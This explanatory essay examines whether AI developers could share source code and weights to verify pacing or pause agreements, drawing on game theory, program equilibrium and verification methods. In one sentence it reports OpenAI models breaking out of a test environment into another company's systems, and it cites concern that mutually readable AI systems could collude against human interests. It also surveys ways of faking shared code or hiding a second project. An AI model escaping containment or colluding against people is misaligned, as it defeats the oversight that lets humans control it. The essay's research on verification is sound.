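# Sharing source code and weights among AI developers as a coordination device: security risks, incentives to deceive, and ways to verify

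## What would AI developers share, and what is the sharing meant to achieve?

Companies that develop and run large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete hard and keep much of what they build secret. Some might still want an agreement with their rivals, for example to meet a common safety standard or to slow down together, and each would want to know whether the others were keeping it. One proposal is that they let each other inspect their source code (the human-readable programs that train and run an AI system) and their model weights (the numbers learned in training that, with the code, determine what a model does). A developer with that access could check what a rival is building rather than rely on what the rival says. The proposal draws on game theory, computer security and arms control.

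### What a developer holds

Training code sets up the model's structure, feeds it data and adjusts the weights step by step. A rival who read it would learn how to keep training stable, make it cheaper and spread the work over thousands of chips. These ideas are often short, so a good engineer could remember several of them without copying any code.

Weights are nearly the opposite case, because sharing them transfers a model's abilities but much less of the method used to produce it. A training run, the computation that produces weights from data and code, can occupy a great many chips for months if the model is large, and the resulting files fit on a few disks. Anyone with those files and matching inference code (the software that runs a finished model and returns its answers) has the product of the run without paying for it, and can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. But nobody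 can tell from billions of numbers how the developer arrived at them. Inference code alone is less valuable, though it would show a rival how cheaply the developer can serve its customers.

Developers could also share their training data, which includes text, code and images, and the worked examples and graded tasks used in the later stages of training. A rival would learn what the developer thinks worth teaching a model, and an inspector might find dangerous material in the data, or the answers to a safety test. The model also runs with standing instructions, filters and programs that let it use tools. The same weights can behave quite differently under different instructions, so an inspector who saw only the weights would miss part of the system.

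Finally, developers keep records of their training runs, including how many chips ran and for how long, how performance changed, intermediate copies of the weights, and failed experiments. A rival could use these records to work out the developer's budget and schedule, and to avoid repeating the failed experiments. For an agreement about the pace of development, the records may matter more than anything else on the list.

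A developer can also compute a hash of any of these files, a short fingerprint that no other file can feasibly match. If a developer shares the hash of its weights today and the weights next year, the recipient can check that the weights haven't changed. Until then, the hash reveals almost nothing about the weights.

### Four ways to share

Public release, the best-known kind of openness, lets anyone download the files. It goes further than keeping an agreement requires, because it also gives the files to people who never joined, and the developer cannot undo the release.

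In an exchange between two developers, each shows the other its files, perhaps to a few named engineers under contract. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says direct collaboration between laboratories could include testing each other's models, reporting incidents, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Most of these require far less sharing than a swap of code or weights. Even so, Felstead worries that fear of antitrust law deters companies from trying. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as competitors restricting output, and also lists trade secrets as a legal risk.

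Disclosure to a third party keeps the files away from rivals. An auditor, a government body or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access close to an employee's) examines the files and reports a verdict, but rivals then have to trust the assessor.

In proof without disclosure, the developer uses cryptography or special hardware to show that a statement about its files is true without letting outsiders see them. For instance, it could show that the model that passed a test is the one now answering customers. Outsiders must instead trust the mathematics and whoever made the chips.

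### The dilemma

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two developers, A and B, each can cooperate by taking a costly precaution or keeping to an agreed limit, or defect by skipping the precaution or exceeding the limit to go faster. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

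| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A defects whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each has reason not to.

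Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the standard account of how competition could lead AI developers to underinvest in safety. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. Its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. All of them end up in roughly the same position as before, but with riskier systems. They use "cooperation" to mean that developers maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing on everything else. Their account assumes that coming first is worth at least a moderate amount, which they grant may be false, since late entrants to a market often do well.

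A can test whether cooperation is rational by comparing its expected payoffs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. With the payoffs above, A can expect 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from defecting. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*. Trust, in the sense of expecting the other side to behave well, therefore gives a developer no reason to cooperate in this game, because it gains by defecting even if it is certain its rival will cooperate.

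A link between the two choices can help. Askell and colleagues point out that when one party moves after the other, the trust that matters is conditional. Let *r* be the chance that B cooperates if A does, and *s* the chance that B cooperates if A defects. A can expect 2*r* from cooperating and 1 + 2*s* from defecting, so A does better by cooperating when *r* − *s* is greater than one half. If B matches A's choice nine times out of ten, A gets an average of 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.

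Sharing is mainly meant to let B see whether A has cooperated, because B cannot match what it cannot see. But if the game is played only once, B still does better to defect after seeing A cooperate, by 3 to 2, so B needs another reason to cooperate. One reason is that the two will meet again. Compared with mutual cooperation, a cheat gains 1 in each round before its partner notices and loses 1 in each round of mutual defection afterwards, so the payoff from cheating depends heavily on how soon the partner notices. Askell and colleagues think repetition generally makes such problems easier, but that very rapid progress in AI would make the race more like a single round. Another possible reason is a decision rule that the other side can read in advance. This is the idea behind program equilibrium, a set of programs, each able to read the others, such that no player gains by submitting a different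 one.

### What sharing does to the incentives

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust (confidence that others will cooperate), shared upside (a large gain from mutual cooperation), low exposure (a small loss if others fail to reciprocate), low advantage (a small gain from exploiting others who cooperate) and shared downside (a bad outcome for everyone if all defect). OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives everyday examples. A maker of USB connectors gains almost nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs would not fit (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up their own inspection body because one company's failure had hurt them all (shared downside).

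Sharing can raise trust if the files are genuine. It can probably also raise the shared upside a little. Felstead argues that developers should test each other's models because outsiders catch what a builder overlooks. Sharing can also strengthen the shared downside, because a developer that reads about a rival's near misses may conclude that an unrestrained race would go worse than it had thought.

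Sharing code can make cooperation riskier, because it exposes the developer that shares and can give the other an advantage. Suppose A hands over its code and keeps to the limit, while B takes the code and races ahead. A's payoff falls from 0 to −1, and B's rises from 3 to 4. Cooperation then brings A 3*r* − 1 and defection 1 + 3*s*, so *r* − *s* has to exceed two thirds instead of one half. The figures are invented, but the direction seems right. Exchanging secrets helps only if it strengthens the link between the two developers' conduct by enough to outweigh the higher stakes.

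Swapping code would also bring the leading developers closer together, and Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leaders are close. But inspection that catches cheating early reduces the advantage of cheating and keeps the honest side from falling further behind. Which effect is larger depends on exactly what the developers share. In 2019, OpenAI advised opening individual systems to more scrutiny "provided that security and IP concerns are addressed", and addressing those concerns is much of the difficulty.

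### Why the question is live

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

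The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI progress, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The full text, reprinted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, does not mention source code or weights. Mutual inspection is one candidate tool, but the signatories have not settled on any. In individual comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI says he does not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google says deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather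 have a plan than panic.

A month earlier, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had been more specific in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. They said this is hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the inputs have many ordinary uses, and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead.

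Commitments since then have outpaced the means to check them. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should improve more slowly. The same month, three state legislators urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement with independent verification, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Six companies then signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire objected in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord's central clause sets out what the companies "believe" they "should" do and binds nobody. By December, the signers had at least agreed to deadlines, including the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials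 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the downsides. They still recommend faster work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement if they came to need one.

### What an agreement would need checked

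Some agreements would limit the size of a training run, usually measured in computation used. Clark's list of things to monitor includes data centres, chip factories and sales of computing hardware, along with thresholds of computation at which stricter rules would apply. The developer's own evidence that it kept to the limit would be the training code and the records of the run.

Other agreements would depend on test results. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. A partner would want to know which tests a developer ran, what the results were, and whether the model that passed is the one in use. The weights matter here, and so do the instructions and filters around them. A hash can show whether the file someone later inspects is the same one that was tested.

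A developer that says it is keeping a pause is making a different kind of claim, that something is absent. Even if it opens every file it admits to having, a partner won't know whether a second team is training another model in a different building. The partner also needs to know what counts as a breach. Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Askell and colleagues concede that their two-way choice between cooperating and defecting is too simple, because companies cooperate by degrees, sometimes fall short without intending to, and may disagree about whether they have fallen short. A commitment to "develop responsibly" is almost impossible to check, so partners need something more specific, such as a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation before a set date.

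### Exposure and deception

Mutual inspection can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. One is exposure, where a partner, or a thief who gets in through the partner, uses what a developer shares to overtake it. This can happen even when every file is genuine and every inspector is competent. In the dilemma, exposure lowers the victim's payoff below 0 and raises the defector's above 3.

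The developer inspecting the shared material may be deceived. The other side may show it an old set of weights, code that is not in use, doctored logs, or genuine files with one project left out. Deception weakens the link between the two developers' choices without changing the payoffs. If A can fool B, B keeps cooperating while A cheats, which raises *s*. If A suspects that B can fool it, A's estimate of *r* falls. Either way, the gap between *r* and *s* shrinks, and cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

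Reducing the risk of deception tends to increase the risk of theft, and vice versa. A developer that shares all its code and weights has little room to deceive its partner, but it exposes a great deal to theft. Sharing only a hash of a file exposes almost nothing, but the partner can use it only to establish that the file hasn't changed since the handover, not that the developer is running that file.

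## Why would reading each other's code make cooperation possible?

In a game played only once, inspection alone doesn't remove the temptation to defect. Game theorists got around this by having each player choose a program to act for it, instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the other before acting. If a player replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, the other program will read different code and may act differently.

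This field is called open-source game theory, though it requires only that the players can read each other's programs, not that the public can. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the idea to institutions too, since one company can read another's bylaws. The theory applies only if the program or document determines what its owner does. A developer's training code usually doesn't, because it shows what the developer is building but doesn't stop the board from voting to exceed an agreed limit. To fit the theory, a developer would have to show the rule that governs its conduct, such as a binding charter, or software that permits a very large training run only if a rival has already broken the agreement.

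### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004, illustrated it with a very simple program that cooperates if the other player's text exactly matches its own and defects otherwise. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) analyses this program with the same payoffs as the dilemma between A and B.

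Suppose A and B both hand in this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If B hands in any other program, the texts differ and A's program defects. B then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are worse than 2, so B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. The chance that B cooperates is 1 if A cooperates (*r*) and 0 if A defects (*s*), which is the widest possible gap. The players don't need to meet more than once or trust each other.

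But requiring an exact match makes the arrangement fragile. If B's engineer adds a comment, an explanatory note that the computer ignores, the program behaves as before, but its text no longer matches A's, so both programs defect. Critch points out that a C++ version and a Python version would defect against each other for the same reason. Two rival developers would have to agree on every character beforehand, and if they can do that, they have probably done much of the coordinating already.

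### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz's general result applies well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by some combination of strategies, with each player randomising independently. They are individually rational if every player gets at least its floor, the amount it could secure even if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1, because a player facing a defector can always defect too.

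The proof extends the copy-matching trick. Each player's program plays its part in the chosen outcome if the other programs' texts are the agreed ones, and otherwise does whatever minimizes the deviator's payoff. A deviator therefore gets no more than its floor, so no player gains by deviating from an outcome that gives each player at least their floor.

Mutual cooperation passes this test, but so do mutual defection and some very lopsided arrangements. Suppose B's program always cooperates while A's tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate or defect. A averages 2.5 and B averages 1. B cannot improve on this, because any other program would trigger the punishment and leave it with 1 at most. So reading code makes cooperation possible, but cooperation is only one of many stable results, and the players still have to settle on one.

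The name "folk theorem" comes from an older result about repeated games. In the version in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), patient players who play the same game repeatedly can reach any individually rational payoffs that are averages of feasible ones. Program equilibrium achieves something similar in a single round, which is useful if AI progress is so fast that the race resembles a game played once, as Askell and colleagues feared.

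Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops. Fortnow (2008) allowed general programs, reduced each player's payoff according to the computing time its program used, and obtained a broader folk theorem. But according to Critch, the programs in that model are about as fragile as the copy-matching program.

### Proving that the other side will cooperate

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, not how it is written. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues studied one called FairBot in 2014. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Comments and formatting make no difference, because the proof concerns behaviour. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

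It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, so it seems that both should search until they give up and then defect. Critch reports that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try the question got it wrong at first. In fact, the two programs cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

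1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose a proof of P exists. Each FairBot eventually finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
3. Step 2 is ordinary reasoning about two short programs, so the proof system can carry it out. The system therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.
5. So a proof of P exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

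Step 4 is the main step in the argument. To prove Löb's theorem, logicians construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that L is provable, and from those two facts it can derive P. So P is provable, and by step 3, P holds. This reasoning proves that if L is provable then P holds, which is what L states. L is therefore provable, and P follows, so neither FairBot has to assume without proof that the other will cooperate.

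The 2014 version put no limit on the proof search, so no real computer could run it. Critch limited each program to proofs of at most *k* characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. If *k* is too small, the FairBots find no proof and defect, but above some threshold they cooperate. He also showed that two quite different programs will cooperate as long as each is fair, meaning that it cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Rivals could therefore cooperate using programs they had each written in their own languages, which copy-matching ruled out.

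Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since put the bounded argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines, but this hardly affects the proof's reliability because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Nobody yet knows how large *k* must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem.

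Small changes to the rule can backfire. In their 2022 work on institutions, Critch and colleagues also consider a more lenient program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. By the five steps above, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", two lenient programs with a large enough *k* each find a proof that both will defect, so both defect. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a lenient program meets FairBot, and Duclaux and colleagues later proved that the lenient program cooperates and FairBot defects. Two companies that cooperate by default could therefore do worse than two that first require proof that the other will cooperate.

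The larger difficulty is that someone has to prove things about the other side. Cooper and colleagues observe that this may be difficult or impossible if the other program is a large neural network. Such proofs might be manageable for a few hundred lines of code that release or withhold computing power, but not for a board of directors or a model with billions of weights.

### Running the other side's program

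The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

The chance of outright cooperation keeps the simulations from going on forever. When two such programs meet, A's simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on, but each program in the chain has a chance *e* of cooperating without running another simulation. With *e* at 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back up the chain, so both players cooperate and each gets 2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. This program instead copies the move its opponent makes in the simulation.

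An unconditional defector gets 3 when the program cooperates outright, which happens with probability *e*, and 1 when the program simulates the defector first. The defector's average is 3*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 2*e*. It could get 2 by submitting the same program as its opponent, so defecting is worse when *e* is below one half.

A player might also cooperate only some of the time, with probability *c*. In this game a player's payoff is 1 if it defects, plus 2 if the other side cooperates. The simulating program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*, so the player's expected payoff is (1 − *c*) + 2(*e* + (1 − *e*)*c*), which simplifies to 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*c*. If *e* is below one half, this rises with *c* to a maximum of 2 at *c* = 1, so defecting occasionally gives a higher expected payoff than always defecting but a lower one than always cooperating.

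Unlike FairBot, though, this program sometimes cooperates with an unconditional defector, so it averages 1 − *e* against one, where a program that always defected would get 1. A smaller *e* reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. The method works on programs that nobody can interpret, which is an advantage with neural networks, but each side needs a copy of the other's program that it can run. For a large AI model, this means handing over the weights or giving the rival some protected way to run them.

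Simulation runs into further problems with more than two players, and an agreement among AI companies would probably have more than two parties. Cooper and colleagues note that if each program simulates each of two others with probability 1 − *e*, every simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. That is more than one whenever *e* is below one half, so the simulations can multiply without end. A program could simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, but if that opponent defects, the program can't distinguish cheating from punishment of a third player who cheated first.

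Their repair gives all the programs a common stream of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. Each program can then simulate all the others and still finish, and together the programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its floor. Their paper also proves that simulation without a common stream cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. Such a stream doesn't seem hard for rival companies to arrange, so this may be one of the smaller obstacles.

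### Programs in competition

Early experience with programs that read each other's code was not encouraging. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 open tournament in which every entry received its opponent's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) collected 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84.2% of the time when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Newer models would presumably do better. But the task was fairly easy, since models didn't have to predict how a program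 would respond to a defection, and nobody had written the programs to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write the programs. Two agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each new match, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff by any means, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. All three types generally did best against the honest agents, but took only moderate advantage of them. Only the deceptive agents frequently used feints, code designed mainly to mislead whoever read it.

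A simulation of evolution then made types with above-average payoffs more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could form a stable population. In a second game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, plain payoff-maximisers displaced both. These results are rather weak support for the idea that readable code favours cooperation. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of readable code, because tit for tat can succeed in a ten-round match without reading any code, and the programs analysed their opponents' code much less after the first match.

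Glass replaced programs with short documents in plain English. One player has a sum of money and either splits it equally or keeps it all, and a language model reads both players' documents to decide which. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared only with players that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, just ahead of the one that always kept the money, even though the scoring penalized sharing only lightly (receiving one share made up for giving about five).

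### Seeing only part of the other program

Rival developers would probably have only partial information about each other's code. In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program therefore receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief is a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. The program cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with reaches a set threshold, called its caution. Transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity is removed by a signal about the opponent.

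They tested eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a bounded FairBot, with payoffs slightly different from those used here. Under full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, as the folk theorem predicts. But when they simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population with a random starting mix ended in full cooperation. This partly answers the question of how players might settle on a good equilibrium, at least among these eight programs.

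When programs were partially transparent, a small increase in transparency could produce full cooperation. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed much less transparency. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the signal reflected how programs behave, and 0.07 was enough when it reflected how similar their code looked. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

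So partners who can tolerate some doubt may not need to see everything, but one shouldn't apply these thresholds to real companies, because they depend on the eight programs. Some of the outcomes also depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question in logic. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also consider the extra cooperation a danger, because AI systems that can read one another might collude against human interests.

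Their most useful result for developers may be a theorem about hidden changes to programs. If each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other side sees, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game (leaving aside players who randomise between programs). In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection. They give the example of testing a program on a fixed set of inputs. Its owner can make it behave well on those inputs and do anything on all the others.

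The theorem implies that what a developer reveals can support cooperation only if it would look different if the developer cheated. The amount revealed is therefore a poor guide to how much cooperation is possible. Training logs that would look the same either way do not help, however extensive they are, while one reliable figure for the number of chips in use might be enough.

### Commitments that collide

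Some critics object that credible commitments can make conflict worse. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but real agreements usually have to divide something. Developers that agree to cap their total computing power, for instance, still have to decide how much each may use. Many divisions could be stable, and each developer prefers a different one. A readable, binding program can make a developer's greedy demand as believable as its promise of restraint.

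The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving AI, describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for a 60% share before seeing the other's demand. The demands add up to 120% and neither AI can back down, so there is no deal. The best response to an opponent that has already locked in 60% is to accept 40%, so each AI has a reason to commit first, without waiting to read the other's program. This is called a commitment race. The table gives each side's share, assuming that they split evenly if neither locks in a demand and get nothing if both do.

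| | B locks in 60% | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60% | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| A waits | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B locking in its demand. A expects 60(1 − *q*) from locking in and 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 − 10*q*, from waiting, so locking in is better whenever *q* is below one fifth. If each side thinks the other is reasonable and will probably wait, both lock in and get nothing.

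One reply is to make commitments conditional. A could commit to demanding 60% unless B has committed to an incompatible demand, in which case A accepts half. If B's program contains the same clause, the clash ends in an even split. But the clause weakens A's demand, because B has no reason to settle for 40% if it knows that a clash will bring it 50%. A developer hoping for 60% will therefore be tempted to leave the clause out. The two sides may also disagree about what fallback is fair, and then they have the same dispute over the fallback.

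Oesterheld and Conitzer propose "safe Pareto improvements." By Levine's account, they start with principals, the people or companies that AI agents act for, who would otherwise tell their agents to play as well as they can. They ask whether the principals can change their agents' available actions and incentives so that no principal does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play.

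In the example above, the two principals could agree that a clash will leave each side with 5% instead of nothing. Neither principal can lose by this, whoever was going to get the 60%, as long as the agents bargain exactly as they did before, as though a clash still meant getting nothing. If the agents count on the 5%, locking in becomes attractive whenever *q* is below two ninths instead of one fifth, and clashes could become more common. Even when the change works, it only reduces the loss from a failed bargain and doesn't settle who gets the larger share.

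Commitment races seem more dangerous for automated agents than for companies, because an agent could bind itself in a fraction of a second, while a company's board can meet again and drop an unreasonable demand. But the board could also drop a promise to slow down. It is hard to see how developers could make their promises binding without making their threats more binding too.

### What the results take for granted

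All these results assume that the code is genuine, that it is what actually runs, and that revealing it has no downside. Critch and colleagues give each institution in their model "full visibility into the other institution's true operating procedures". Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency among the limitations of their experiments. Duclaux and colleagues restrict how much a program learns about its opponent, but what it learns still comes from the program the opponent really submitted. Fortnow lowers players' payoffs for using computing time, but not for letting a rival read their code.

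AI developers can't take any of this for granted. One could show its partners faked code, or genuine code that isn't the code it runs. Either way, it could change its conduct without changing what its partners see, and by the theorem on hidden changes the players would be back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A developer that shares a leading model's weights also reveals one of the most valuable things it owns, whereas the programs in these games are worth nothing outside them.

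## How can a developer know that the code it was shown is the code that runs?

Jesse Clifton gives an example of the problem in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation. Two robots play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each can read the other's program, and each makes its move by pressing a button. Suppose each program cooperates only with its exact copy, and the two programs match. Both then output "cooperate". But if nobody has checked that the output controls the button, one robot may still press "defect" and get a payoff of 3 while the other gets 0.

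Clifton calls this a credibility gap. He suggests that research on proofs about physical objects might help close it, but leaves the question open. The missing property is code identity, meaning that the code or weights an inspector sees are the ones that run. A dishonest developer could substitute different code or weights at many points, including when a compiler translates the source code into instructions a chip can run, when engineers copy the resulting file and the weights onto servers, and when other software decides which server answers which customer.

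### Now, later, and nothing else

"This is our code" can mean that the code is running now, that it will still be running next month, or that the developer is running nothing else, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A partner can find out whether some code is running now by observing the physical machine. With a simple computer, an engineer could attach probes to the processor, copy its memory and work backwards to the program. This isn't realistic for a model spread over thousands of chips. A partner could instead arrive without warning and check the machine's logs against both the source code and what it has seen the system do from outside, since logs that must match both are harder to fake.

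An inspection is much weaker evidence of what code will run next month than of what is running that day, because a developer that can install software can replace it an hour after the inspectors leave. The partner needs either repeated checks or a machine that reports changes automatically, for instance through remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which software it is running.

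The claim that nothing else is running is the hardest to establish. A developer can support the other two claims by letting the partner examine a machine, but to rule out a second project, the partner would have to know about every computer the developer owns, rents or borrows. Inspecting most of them would not rule out a project on the rest. Yet an agreement to slow down depends mainly on this claim. A secret second project is also a hidden change of the kind Duclaux and colleagues analysed, because the partner sees the same thing whether or not the project exists.

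### Rebuilding a system while the other side watches

Tim Freeman proposed a way for one AI system to prove to another what code it runs. The idea came up in online discussions of how advanced AIs might cooperate, and it avoids having to examine a finished machine, which could hide almost anything. To prove to B that it runs source code S, system A would do the following:

1. A agrees to let a new machine replace it.
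2. A and B jointly monitor the construction of the new machine, and both see that it will run S.
3. A shuts down and gives the new machine all its resources.

B can then do the same for A. The method verifies the code running now fairly well, because B has watched the machine being put together from parts it could check. It could also verify the code that runs later, if S includes a rule against changing S and the hardware enforces that rule. Whether it can rule out other running code depends on whether the "all" in the last step holds.

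Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same discussions, noticed that two systems could use this process to merge. A and B first exchange proposals until they agree on a program. They then build one machine to run it, with each watching the construction. Once it is built, both shut down and hand over their resources to it. Dai called this "secure joint construction". It would let AIs enforce agreements without a court.

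Dai conjectured that merging and reading each other's code would allow AIs the same forms of cooperation. He reasoned that AIs able to read each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, which would make them effectively one machine spread over several places. Conversely, AIs that had merged into one machine could choose to spread it out.

Two other participants formalized the conjecture and found a gap. Suppose A and B submit the same program, and each attaches a 0 or a 1. The program adds the numbers and follows A's preferred plan if the sum is even and B's if it is odd. As long as A picks its number at random, the sum is equally likely to be odd or even whatever B picks, and vice versa. This gives the players a fair coin toss that neither can bias, which would help two developers who each want the larger share of a computing cap. In the first version of the model,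 the merged machine could not coordinate the players' moves in this way. Once the participants allowed it to choose at random among joint plans, the two approaches were equivalent, and both could reach any outcome that gives each player, on average, at least what it could secure alone.

This result assumes secure construction, so it doesn't show that merging avoids the problem of proving which code runs. Dai argued that merging was as plausible as reading code because both would depend on the same technology.

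### Cheating on the handover

One objection was that a party might refuse to transfer its resources after the joint machine was built. Dai replied that the machine could be programmed so that neither side loses anything by transferring first. If only one party transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both parties transfer theirs.

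Another participant asked for something more rigorous, in the form of two short programs that anyone could write and run. Dai answered with a simplified game. A trusted service builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player decides whether to transfer its resources, and the machine then makes the moves of every player that did. Suppose A and B submit the same program, which cooperates if both have transferred and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 2. If B holds back, the machine defects on A's behalf, and B gets at most 1. B loses out only because the machine can detect that it held back. Players in the simplified game transfer everything or nothing, but a real participant could hand over nine tenths of its computers without disclosing the rest.

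The example also depends on both players submitting identical text, as in Tennenholtz's copy-matching program. The sceptic had asked for one that did not.

In a later discussion, a critic argued that building a common successor only moves the problem, because either party could secretly build a second successor loyal to itself, or pretend to shut down. A defender replied that a neutral site still helps. When each side inspects the other's premises, the host controls the surroundings and has secrets to protect. At a joint building site, neither side controls much and neither has to open its own laboratory. This seems right about the joint machine, but it doesn't address a second successor, which a cheat would build somewhere else.

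Someone else suggested keeping the other side's spare computers busy with puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check, so that no capacity remains for a secret project. This requires knowing how much computing power the other side has in total, and the other side could still free some up by finding a faster way to solve the puzzles. The proposer thought it might work for short periods, or between parties of very unequal power.

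A more general defence of verification was an analogy to airport security. A checkpoint only has to make smuggling not worth the effort and risk, so that passengers who could go through honestly prefer to. Its designers needn't be cleverer than every smuggler. The analogy is weaker when the stakes are high, because a developer that deceives its rivals might gain a lasting lead, while a smuggler who beats the checkpoint gains one shipment.

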